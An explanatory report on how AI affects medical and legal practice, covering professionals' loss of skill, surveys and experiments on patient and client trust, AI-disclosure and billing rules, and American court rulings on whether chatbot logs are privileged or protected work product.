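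AI may also change which tasks juniors get to practise. Law firms have traditionally trained them on research, document review and first drafts, and have billed clients for much of that time. AI now does this work quickly. If clients stop paying for juniors to do it, juniors will lose the practice unless the firm bears the cost, and Schwarcz suspects that many firms care little about their lawyers' long-term development. AI scribes may have a similar effect in medicine, since writing a note from scratch makes a junior doctor decide which symptoms matter. So far, the evidence is mostly predictions, and good figures on how juniors' work has changed are lacking.

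### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills become less necessary over time. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

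That worked because the new technique became able to handle its own complications. For AI, the case depends partly on how often professionals have to work without it. Let u be the share of examinations without the tool, g the percentage points of detection gained with it, and l the points lost without it. Relying on the tool raises average detection if:

(1 − u) × g > u × l

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled gain of 8.1 points from 20 randomised trials. If unaided detection falls by 6.0 points, as it did in their own study, average detection still rises unless more than 57% of examinations are done without AI. However, they suspect that using AI had also lowered the unaided rates in those trials, which would exaggerate the gain. If it lowered them by the full 6.0 points, the real gain is 2.1 points and the threshold drops to 26%. The Polish centres saw no gain, since detection with AI stayed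 below its earlier unaided level. Whether doctors can safely let the skill lapse therefore depends as much on how well the tool works as on how much skill they lose.

An average also doesn't show what happens when professionals lose a tool. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A firm can retrain its staff before it withdraws a tool, but a doctor whose software fails halfway through a procedure has to manage with whatever skill is left.

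A tool that gives a wrong answer is harder to deal with than one that stops working, because the professional first has to notice the error. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who learn to scan only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. A radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided cannot meaningfully review the AI's reading of it. A doctor can safely forget how to calculate a dose by hand, however, if a second, independent program checks the result.

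*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence, then monitoring their skills over time. Regular AI-free days, like those in the Polish centres, would give professionals practice and show whether their unaided performance was declining. Patients seen on those days would miss any benefit from the AI, so hospitals would have to weigh that loss against the skill preserved.

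## Do patients and clients trust AI-assisted advice, and must they be told?

Most Americans say they would accept AI in their medical care if a clinician stayed in control, but in experiments people trust a doctor less when they learn the doctor uses AI. Researchers know much less about lawyers' clients. Whether professionals must disclose their use of AI depends on the place and the task. Texas requires doctors to tell patients about AI used in diagnosis, while California requires a notice only on AI-generated clinical messages that no licensed provider has reviewed. American lawyers have no general duty to tell clients they use AI, but they must in some situations.

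### Why surveys of patients disagree

Two surveys reported in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, as long as a clinician could review and override them. A month earlier, *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presented a Stanford-led survey by ARISE, a research network that evaluates medical AI. In that survey, only about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI.

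The wording probably explains much of the gap. Gallup's question included a safeguard, while ARISE's did not specify how the doctor would use the tool, so some respondents may have pictured a doctor copying an answer from a chatbot.

ARISE also let people say they were neutral. Nearly a third did, and roughly two fifths were uncomfortable. The comfortable and neutral groups together were a little over half, close to Gallup's figure, so the two polls may reflect much the same public opinion. People with no firm view can easily say yes when the question states that a doctor will provide oversight.

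A third survey supports this explanation. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, questioned 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Respondents were generally open to AI for administrative and medical tasks but largely did not want it working without human oversight (Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). Yet 60% would feel uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). More than half accepted AI analysis of scans and laboratory results if a professional supervised it (CBS News, *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, 2026).

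The same people gave these answers in the same week, so differences in sample or date cannot explain why the answers differ. However, reading a scan is a narrower task than choosing a treatment, and some people may have accepted AI scan-reading for that reason rather than because of the supervision.

| Survey | What the question described | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI decisions on diagnosis or treatment that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable |
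| ARISE | Healthcare providers using AI | About a quarter comfortable, nearly a third neutral |
| Pew | A provider relying on AI for the respondent's diagnosis and treatment | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable, 10% unsure |

All three surveys aimed to represent American adults. Pew's margin of error was 1.8 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between its 30% and Gallup's majority. Timing could matter more, since academic surveys are often published long after their fieldwork, so ARISE's answers may be older than Gallup's. But it is unclear whether acceptance of AI is rising or falling. Vaidya reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI decisions, whereas a poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that only 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

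### Who is more comfortable

Comfort with AI in medical care rises with income and education. In the Pew survey, 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Men were also more comfortable (36%) than women (24%). In the ARISE survey, 46.3% of college graduates favoured doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. Handler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health.

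Of the people who had already used AI for healthcare, 36.6% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret test results, compared with 10.4% of those who hadn't. People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so this difference doesn't show that using AI builds trust.

Patients also seem to trust doctors more than the institutions involved in healthcare AI. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies or the government would handle healthcare AI. Only a quarter felt that way about doctors. In the ARISE survey, 88.4% thought a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan.

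### What clinicians think their patients want

Clinicians may underestimate how many patients would accept AI. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were. The figures appear to come from the Gallup poll. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) adds that patients were more comfortable with such decisions than doctors were, so some doctors may be assuming that patients share their doubts.

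The gap depends on which measure of patients' views is right. If clinicians were predicting answers to Pew's question, 36% would be slightly too high. Clinicians who think patients dislike AI may be imagining AI used without oversight, which most patients do have reservations about.

Patients and doctors both worry about AI's effect on their relationship. In Pew's survey, 47% of respondents expected AI to make that relationship worse and 10% expected AI to improve it. In the American Medical Association survey, physicians were most concerned about AI's effects on the relationship and on patients' privacy.

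### When only the label changes

In surveys, people predict how they would react to AI-assisted advice. Researchers can measure actual reactions in an experiment by showing everyone the same advice and changing only where they believe it came from.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two studies with 2,280 people. Participants read scenarios in which a patient received medical advice. The advice was identical but was labelled as coming from a human physician, AI, or a human physician working with AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic with either AI label than with the human one, and were less willing to follow it.

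The result for the combined label doesn't contradict the Gallup poll, in which a clinician's oversight made AI acceptable to most people. Gallup's respondents judged whether supervised AI was good enough, while Reis and colleagues compared it with a doctor working without AI. A patient can find supervised AI acceptable and still prefer a doctor who doesn't use it.

The same researchers then tested whether AI use affects how people see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults saw advertisements for fictitious doctors and rated the doctors on five-point scales. Some advertisements mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

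| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administrative | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnostic | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Therapeutic | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, even when doctors used it for paperwork, which has little to do with medical skill. The differences between the three kinds of use were not statistically significant. The drops were modest, from 0.14 to 0.46 points. Participants knew almost nothing else about the doctors, so the mention of AI probably stood out more than it would in a real practice.

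*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* reports a larger effect from another randomised experiment. Among Republicans, the average score for intention to seek the doctor's help was 0.56 when the doctor did not use AI and 0.32 when the doctor did. Moderate and extensive use of AI did not differ significantly in their effect, so people seem to react more to whether a doctor uses AI than to how much.

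An existing relationship may soften the reaction. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology, and those who had known their doctor for years relied on that history. Focus groups are small, and participants may say what sounds reasonable in front of others. But these participants were thinking about their own doctors, while the people in the experiments were judging strangers.

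### How clinicians judge colleagues who use AI

Using AI can also affect a doctor's reputation among colleagues. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, randomly assigned 276 practising clinicians to read about a physician who used no generative AI, used it to verify a decision, or used it as the primary tool for the decision. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 without AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify the decision and 3.79 when AI was the primary tool.

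The clinicians were judging only a description, and doubts about a doctor who relies mainly on a chatbot are reasonable. Their lower rating of a doctor who uses AI to verify a decision is harder to justify, since checking a second source is usually a sign of care. The clinicians also recognised that AI could help with accuracy. Doctors who expect to lose their colleagues' respect for using AI have a motive to use it without saying so, which makes it harder for hospitals to learn where the tools fail.

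Professionals favour work they believe is human even when they cannot tell it from AI work. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written it. They rated the expert and AI advice about equally for scientific quality and empathy, and they guessed who had written it with about chance accuracy. But they gave higher ratings to the advice they believed an expert had written.

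### Legal advice

The closest evidence from law comes from *Objection Overruled!* (2025), in which Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 lay people. They asked participants how willing they would be to act on legal advice written by either lawyers or an LLM. Participants were more willing to act on the LLM's advice when the advice had no label, and a second experiment replicated this result. When participants knew the source, they were about equally willing to act on either.

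In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the LLM's advice from the lawyers' advice. They scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is only slightly better than chance. The lawyers' answers were longer, and the LLM's used more complex language, which participants may have taken as a sign of expertise.

The label removed the LLM's advantage but did not make people prefer the lawyer, a milder effect than in the medical experiments. The study could not show whether people were right to follow the LLM, because it measured their willingness to act on the advice and not whether the advice was sound.

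None of the participants was paying a lawyer or had a case of their own at stake. A client facing eviction might be more cautious, or might be glad of any clear answer. Experiments with paying clients are lacking, and the available surveys mostly cover companies. In the *2025 Generative AI in Professional Services Report* by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, most corporate legal departments wanted their outside law firms to use generative AI, but most didn't know whether those firms did. Corporate clients have in-house lawyers who can judge the work and negotiate the bill, so their answers are a poor guide to what a person getting divorced would think.

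### What people say and what they do

People use AI for health advice much more than they say they trust it. An earlier survey of more than 5,500 adults by Gallup and West Health, a group of American health organisations, found that a quarter had used an AI tool for health information or advice. Only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy, yet about 14 million adults reported skipping a visit to a provider after using AI. In the Ohio State poll, 51% said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional, a larger share than were open to AI in their care.

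The Ohio State figure is hard to reconcile with Gallup's, because twice as many people had apparently relied on AI for important decisions as had used it for health at all. Use has grown since Gallup's survey, but probably not that quickly, so the questions must have measured different things. Even so, both polls show people acting on advice from a tool they have doubts about. This may be because an AI answer is free and immediate, while an appointment may cost money and take weeks to get.

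These figures cover people who turned to AI on their own. There is less evidence on how people behave when a provider offers AI. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a healthcare provider and 26% for one by AI. A sign-up is better evidence than a stated preference, because people were choosing something they expected to receive. But the study predates ChatGPT and offered AI in place of a human rather than alongside one.

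Most patients have had no chance to react to their own doctor's use of AI because they don't know about it. In the June Pew survey, 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had and 46% were not sure (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Yet most physicians in the American Medical Association survey used AI at work. The two surveys measure different things, since a doctor who uses AI may not use it for every patient, but many of the patients who answered no were probably wrong.

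### Whether trust follows quality

Trust helps patients only if they trust good advice more than bad. The experiments by Reis and colleagues show one way this can fail, since people rated identically worded advice lower when they were told AI was involved.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025) shows the opposite mistake. Shekar and colleagues gave 300 people without medical training answers to health questions, some written by doctors and some by an LLM. Physicians had graded the LLM's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from AI. They said they would probably follow even the LLM's low-accuracy answers, which they rated about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

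People seem to judge advice by whether it sounds right. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice somewhat more credible when it came from a licensed nurse than from AI. But whether the recommendation was intuitive mattered more, particularly when the health risk was high. This is a problem for any adviser whose correct answer is surprising. For example, a patient with back pain may expect rest and a scan, when the better advice is often to keep moving and skip the scan.

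People are more likely to choose AI when they are told it is accurate. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, a survey experiment published in 2023, 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% chose an AI clinic. Some had read a statement from their own doctor that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists. Reading this statement raised the odds of choosing AI by 48%, enough to raise a 43% share to about 53%.

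Other changes also raised the odds, without any claim about accuracy. They rose by 25% when the doctor said that they had been recommending the AI clinic to all their patients and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments, and by 27% when the clinic promised to listen carefully to the patient's preferences. In each case the patient relied on the doctor's or clinic's word and could not check it, so a false claim of accuracy might have worked equally well.

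Patients' trust is therefore a poor test of whether a tool is safe. In the first Kenyan study, too, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere. Telling people that AI was involved does not solve this problem, because it does not show them how good the advice is.

### When American lawyers must tell clients

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of lawyers in the United States, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form. The guidance is influential, but a lawyer can be disciplined only under the rules of a state where they practise.

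Opinion 512 does not require lawyers to announce every use of AI. Under the duty to communicate, a lawyer has to tell the client in several situations:

- The client asks how the lawyer did the work or whether AI played a part.
- The engagement agreement or the client's own guidelines for outside lawyers require it.
- The AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle on the strength of its prediction of the outcome.
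- The use of AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee.

Otherwise, whether a lawyer must tell the client depends on the facts, including the client's expectations and the sensitivity of the information. A lawyer who uses AI to suggest headings for a memo probably need not mention it. A lawyer who relies on an AI forecast when advising a client to reject a $50,000 settlement should say so, because the client may want to know how far the lawyer's own judgement supports the advice.

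Some AI tools learn from what users type, so information about one client could later appear in an answer to someone else. Before entering a client's information into such a tool, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent, which is a stricter requirement than telling the client about the tool. The lawyer must explain why they want to use it and what the particular risks are, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

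A lawyer's duty to tell clients about AI use is separate from any court rule on disclosing AI in filings, so a lawyer may have to tell the judge in one case and the client in another.

### Billing for AI-assisted work

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent on the work. In an example from Opinion 512, a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool, which then drafts a pleading. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

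Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and would need five hours to draft a document unaided, for a bill of $1,500. If the lawyer instead spends 15 minutes prompting an AI tool and two hours checking the result, the bill is $675. The client gets the whole saving, and the lawyer has to find other work to make up the lost income. The rule therefore protects the client but gives an hourly lawyer little financial reason to use the tool.

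A flat fee avoids that problem because the lawyer keeps the benefit of finishing early. But the ABA warns that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee if AI makes the work much quicker. This sensibly protects a client who agreed to $1,500 without knowing that the job would take minutes. However, applying the warning strictly would turn a flat fee back into an hourly one. A client who pays a fixed price for a sound contract may not mind how long it took, particularly if the lawyer accepts the risk of other jobs taking longer than planned.

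An AI tool that is part of a law firm's general equipment, like a word processor, counts as overhead, and the firm should not bill for it separately unless the client has agreed in advance. If an outside provider charges for each use, the firm may pass on the actual cost. Lawyers may not charge a client for learning to use a tool they will need for their work generally, unless the client asked for that tool and agreed to pay for the training.

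Clients can learn little from an invoice about how their lawyer used AI. An entry for "drafting, 2.3 hours" looks the same whether the lawyer wrote the document or corrected an AI draft. Medicine has no close equivalent, since patients and insurers mostly pay for a visit or procedure, not for the time a doctor spends on the note.

### California and Texas rules for health care

Under the general duty to obtain informed consent, doctors must explain a treatment, its risks and the alternatives, but they have not traditionally had to disclose the books or software they consulted. Some American states have added specific rules about AI.

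California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of an email or letter and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

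Texas has two laws on disclosing AI use to patients. Senate Bill 1188, in effect since 1 September 2025, lets health care practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. They must review the AI-generated records and tell patients that they use AI. House Bill 149, a broader AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires health service providers to disclose AI use no later than the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It is debatable whether this requirement covers private practices, because it refers back to a duty the law imposes on government agencies.

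California and Texas treat a doctor's review differently. Suppose an LLM drafts an explanation of a woman's blood test and suggests that she has an underactive thyroid. If the software sends the message by itself, California requires a notice. If her doctor reads and approves it first, California doesn't require one, but Texas would still require the doctor to disclose that AI helped with the diagnosis.

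California's exemption for reviewed messages makes sense if review turns the draft into the doctor's own advice. It also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, which may protect patients more than a notice would. But review can be superficial. Clinicians often miss errors in AI output, and patients who aren't told that AI was used have no reason to look for them.

The public wants more disclosure than California requires. In the Pew survey, 80% said a provider should tell them if AI is used to explain laboratory results, 81% if it is used to make a diagnosis or analyse scans, 72% if it is used to take notes during an appointment, and 56% if it is used for scheduling. California's law mostly doesn't cover AI scribes because it applies to messages to patients, not the medical record. Recording a visit, however, raises separate questions of consent.

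### How Australia's regulators approach it

Australian regulators rely on professional guidance more than on detailed statutes. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, which oversees the country's registered health professions, advises practitioners to tell patients about their use of AI and consider any concerns patients raise. The amount of detail depends on the use: a practitioner whose imaging software includes AI need not explain how it works, but one who uses AI to record a consultation should explain how the tool works and what it means for the patient's personal information.

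In December 2024, the legal regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia issued a joint statement that goes further than the ABA on disclosure. It advises lawyers to record when and how they used AI in a matter and to tell the client. Its approach to fees is similar to the ABA's. Bills should reflect the work people actually did, and time spent correcting AI output should not make a matter more expensive.

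### Whether telling people helps

The case for disclosure begins with the patient's right to decide. In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about AI use, 53% felt they had little or no say over it, and 63% wanted more say. Some patients have particular reasons to object, such as a past misdiagnosis by software or a condition they don't want a technology company to know about, but they can't object if nobody tells them AI is being used.

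Disclosure may also help to catch errors, because patients and clients often know the facts of their own case better than the professional does. A patient who knows that software drafted the note has a reason to read it online, and may notice that it lists an aspirin allergy they don't have. A legal client who knows that AI summarised their emails can point out the one it left out. Researchers have not yet tested how many mistakes patients and clients would find.

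There is also a practical reason to tell patients and clients about AI use. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people had less trust in someone who admitted using AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. A doctor who doesn't tell a patient avoids the smaller loss of trust but risks the larger one if the patient finds out.

One argument against requiring disclosure is that people ignore most notices. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that required disclosures rarely improve decisions, because people don't read them, don't understand them or can't use what they learn. A line about AI in a clinic's registration forms is likely to fail for the same reasons. And if almost every practice uses AI, almost every practice will give the same notice, so it won't help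 people choose between practices.

A vague notice can also leave a patient no better informed. Among the Pew respondents who knew a provider had used AI in their care, only 22% said they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Doctors may struggle to explain it, since only 20% of the healthcare providers in the figures Yesil reports had formal training in these tools.

Notices could also do harm if they frighten people away from something useful. Participants in the study of fictitious doctors were less willing to book with a doctor who used AI only for administration. If women avoided breast screening because a clinic announced that AI would read their scans, some would lose the benefit of earlier detection.

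The effect may be smaller once people are in care. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) asked members of a patient survey panel to rate replies to hypothetical health questions. Respondents liked the AI-drafted replies slightly better than the human ones. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and most remained satisfied. A clinic that hides AI use to protect patients' confidence therefore denies them their right to know for a small gain.

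Letting people refuse the use of AI is harder than telling them about it. A doctor can easily switch off an AI scribe for one visit. But a hospital that has reorganised its screening around AI may not have a second radiologist available, and a client who wants research done without AI may have to pay for more hours. Where no alternative exists, the professional should say so, because a patient who signs a consent form with no option to decline is only acknowledging that they were informed.

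The case for telling people is strongest when they can act on the information, such as when the AI's output shapes an important decision, no professional has fully checked it, or the patient could correct the facts it relied on. A specific explanation at that moment ("software suggested this diagnosis, I agree because of your blood test, and we can get a second opinion") is more useful to the patient than a general notice signed in the waiting room. For scheduling software, a page on the clinic's website is probably enough. A trial could randomly assign clinics to use a general notice or a specific explanation, then measure what patients understand, how many decline the use of AI and how many errors they report.

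## Are confidences safe when AI is used?

Confidential information is safer in a tool that a hospital or law firm has contracted for than in a consumer chatbot, but a court may be able to order its disclosure in either case. American judges have mostly protected what people wrote with AI to prepare their own civil cases. In a criminal case, however, a judge let prosecutors read a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, even though the defendant had meant to discuss them with his lawyers. In medicine, privacy law governs what AI companies may do with patients' information, and separate laws govern recording conversations.

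### Where the information goes

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she signed a false invoice because her manager told her to. The LLM processes her words on the provider's servers. The provider usually stores the conversation in a log so that she can return to it, and companies that supply its computing may hold copies. If the provider trains on users' chats, her words can affect the model's internal numbers, and deleting the chat later does not undo that. An AI scribe can leave three records of one medical visit: the audio, the transcript and the draft note.

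For a consumer account, who else may see the log depends on the provider's standard terms. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, describes the policy that applied to Claude's users in 2025. Under that policy, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used both for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a lawsuit even without a subpoena.

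A professional account can have stricter terms. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, lists the terms a litigant's AI provider must accept before the litigant may give it the other side's confidential documents:

| | Typical consumer account | Terms required in *Morgan* |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Contract forbids it |
| Sharing with other companies | Provider's policy may allow it for many purposes | Only if essential to the service, under equally strict duties |
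| Deletion | Provider's policy sets the timing | Customer can have all confidential information deleted on request |

The litigant must also keep written proof of these terms. Dominguez Braswell accepted that the terms rule out most free and cheap tools. Many paid individual plans have the same data terms as the free version, so paying for a subscription is not enough.

A contract cannot override a court order. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover its Enterprise customers or customers whose contracts provided for no storage. A no-storage contract is the best protection because it leaves the provider with no logs to hand over.

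The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, but a second judge upheld the order, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The users whose chats were in the logs had no part in the dispute. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone whose chat describes her job, her manager and the invoice.

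### Two kinds of legal protection

A court can order disclosure despite a lawyer's duty of confidentiality, unless the communication is privileged. Under the federal test that Rakoff applied, a privileged communication must be between client and lawyer, confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. Sharing it with an outsider usually ends the protection.

The work-product doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on the weak points of a witness's story. This protection is easier to keep, because it is generally lost only when the material is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so the woman's opponent can still ask her under oath whether she signed the invoice.

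### *United States v. Heppner*

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, but before his arrest, he used Claude to write reports on the likely charges and how he might answer them. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home in November 2025. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court had ruled on the dispute over them.

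Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the documents were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy meant that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to judge, since Heppner said he had wanted to prepare for talks with his lawyers. But his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude "might arguably" have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when helping a lawyer understand a client's books.

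Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Even if Heppner typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by doing so. Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, because Heppner had not prepared them at his lawyers' request and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

The reasoning about confidentiality is open to challenge, because a client can email a lawyer without losing privilege even though email companies also store messages and disclose them under court orders. Anthropic's policy, however, also allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it voluntarily.

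A business contract that forbids both would answer that objection, but the chatbot would still not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore argues that the ruling also threatens some business tools that let employees ask legal questions. Lanphear, in *Think Before You Prompt*, thinks privilege should cover an employee who uses a company tool on a lawyer's instructions, but notes that no court has yet adopted that theory.

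### Whether *Warner* conflicts with *Heppner*

On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan magistrate judge reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (Patti, 2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case, and the defendants wanted all documents and information about her use of AI in the lawsuit.

Patti held that they had asked too late. He also held that, even if they had asked in time, the material was protected as work product and had little or no relevance. Using ChatGPT did not waive that protection, he reasoned, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and an opponent was unlikely to obtain the chats through it.

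The two outcomes are compatible. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, and the FBI had found his documents under a search warrant. Warner represented herself in a civil case, and her opponents were asking her to produce the material. The judges also don't disagree about privilege, which is easier to lose than work-product protection. Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* (2026) concludes that such cases depend on how someone used the tool and whether it suited the task.

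They do conflict on whether a person can create work product without a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and he rejected an earlier decision that had applied it more widely. Patti relied on Rule 26(b)(3) of the federal civil rules, which protects material prepared "by or for" a party. Patti's reading is better for civil cases because the rule's text does not require a lawyer. Rakoff did not analyse that rule. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls Rakoff's refusal of work-product protection surprising even for a criminal case.

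### Later rulings

Most later decisions have favoured the person who used AI. In *Morgan*, a Colorado employment case from March 2026, Dominguez Braswell held that a man representing himself could claim work-product protection for his AI use. Using Gmail as an example, she reasoned that passing information through another company's system does not mean giving up all privacy. He still had to name any AI tool he had used on the defendant's confidential files, because he had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy.

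In June, a New York state judge blocked an attempt to get the records from the AI company instead. In *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) cancelled subpoenas for a self-represented defendant's prompts and uploads and the AI's answers, as National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026) explains.

*Tate*, a Texas commercial case decided the day before *Assini*, contrasts most sharply with *Heppner*. An executive had used ChatGPT to work through a dispute involving his company, and the judge read the conversations privately and protected most of them. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the company still had to disclose any documents from the lawsuit that it had shared with ChatGPT. The firm describes *Heppner* as holding that using AI gives up work-product protection,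 but when Rakoff discussed giving up protection, he was referring to privilege. Texas has its own broadly worded work-product rule, which helps explain the different result.

Prompts that lawyers write themselves have the strongest protection from disclosure. Lanphear cites *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 decision that treated such prompts as a record of the lawyer's own thinking. A lawyer can still lose that protection by using the material. In a New York case, a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript while questioning a witness, and the court ordered production of the whole exchange.

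All of these are trial court decisions, so other courts are free to disagree.

### Barring open tools from a case

Litigants also receive their opponents' confidential information, because American courts make each side hand over relevant documents. The courts often issue a protective order that limits what the recipient may do with these documents. Judges now have to decide how such orders apply to AI.

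The broadest restriction comes from *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a March 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. Residents near a chemical plant were suing over its emissions. The protective order already limited confidential documents to closed AI tools, which are secure and do not use the documents to train a model for other customers. The companies asked the court to extend this limit to every document exchanged in the case, and Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed.

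The residents objected that they were free to post the non-confidential documents on a website, so putting them into a chatbot could do no more harm. Mitchell replied that open tools gather information on a new scale and that nobody can reliably get it back. The residents had a point, since AI companies also train on public websites. But lawyers sometimes hand over a privileged document by mistake and are entitled to its return, which may be impossible once a model has trained on it. Mitchell also expected companies to disclose more if they were not worried about where their documents would end up.

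The ruling relied partly on facts about these companies, such as their place in an industry classed as critical infrastructure. The residents had not estimated what closed tools would cost them. Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan* covers only confidential information, and she acknowledged that it still disadvantages people without lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that a California judge in *Litton v. Roblox* refused to add AI restrictions to the court's model order, but only because his standing order already dealt with AI.

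### When access counts as submission

An AI agent can open files and carry out tasks by itself, so it can read a document that nobody has pasted or uploaded. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes how this caused trouble for Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. Before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool, he had to certify in writing that the tool was secure, that no unauthorised person could see the files and that he could delete them from it.

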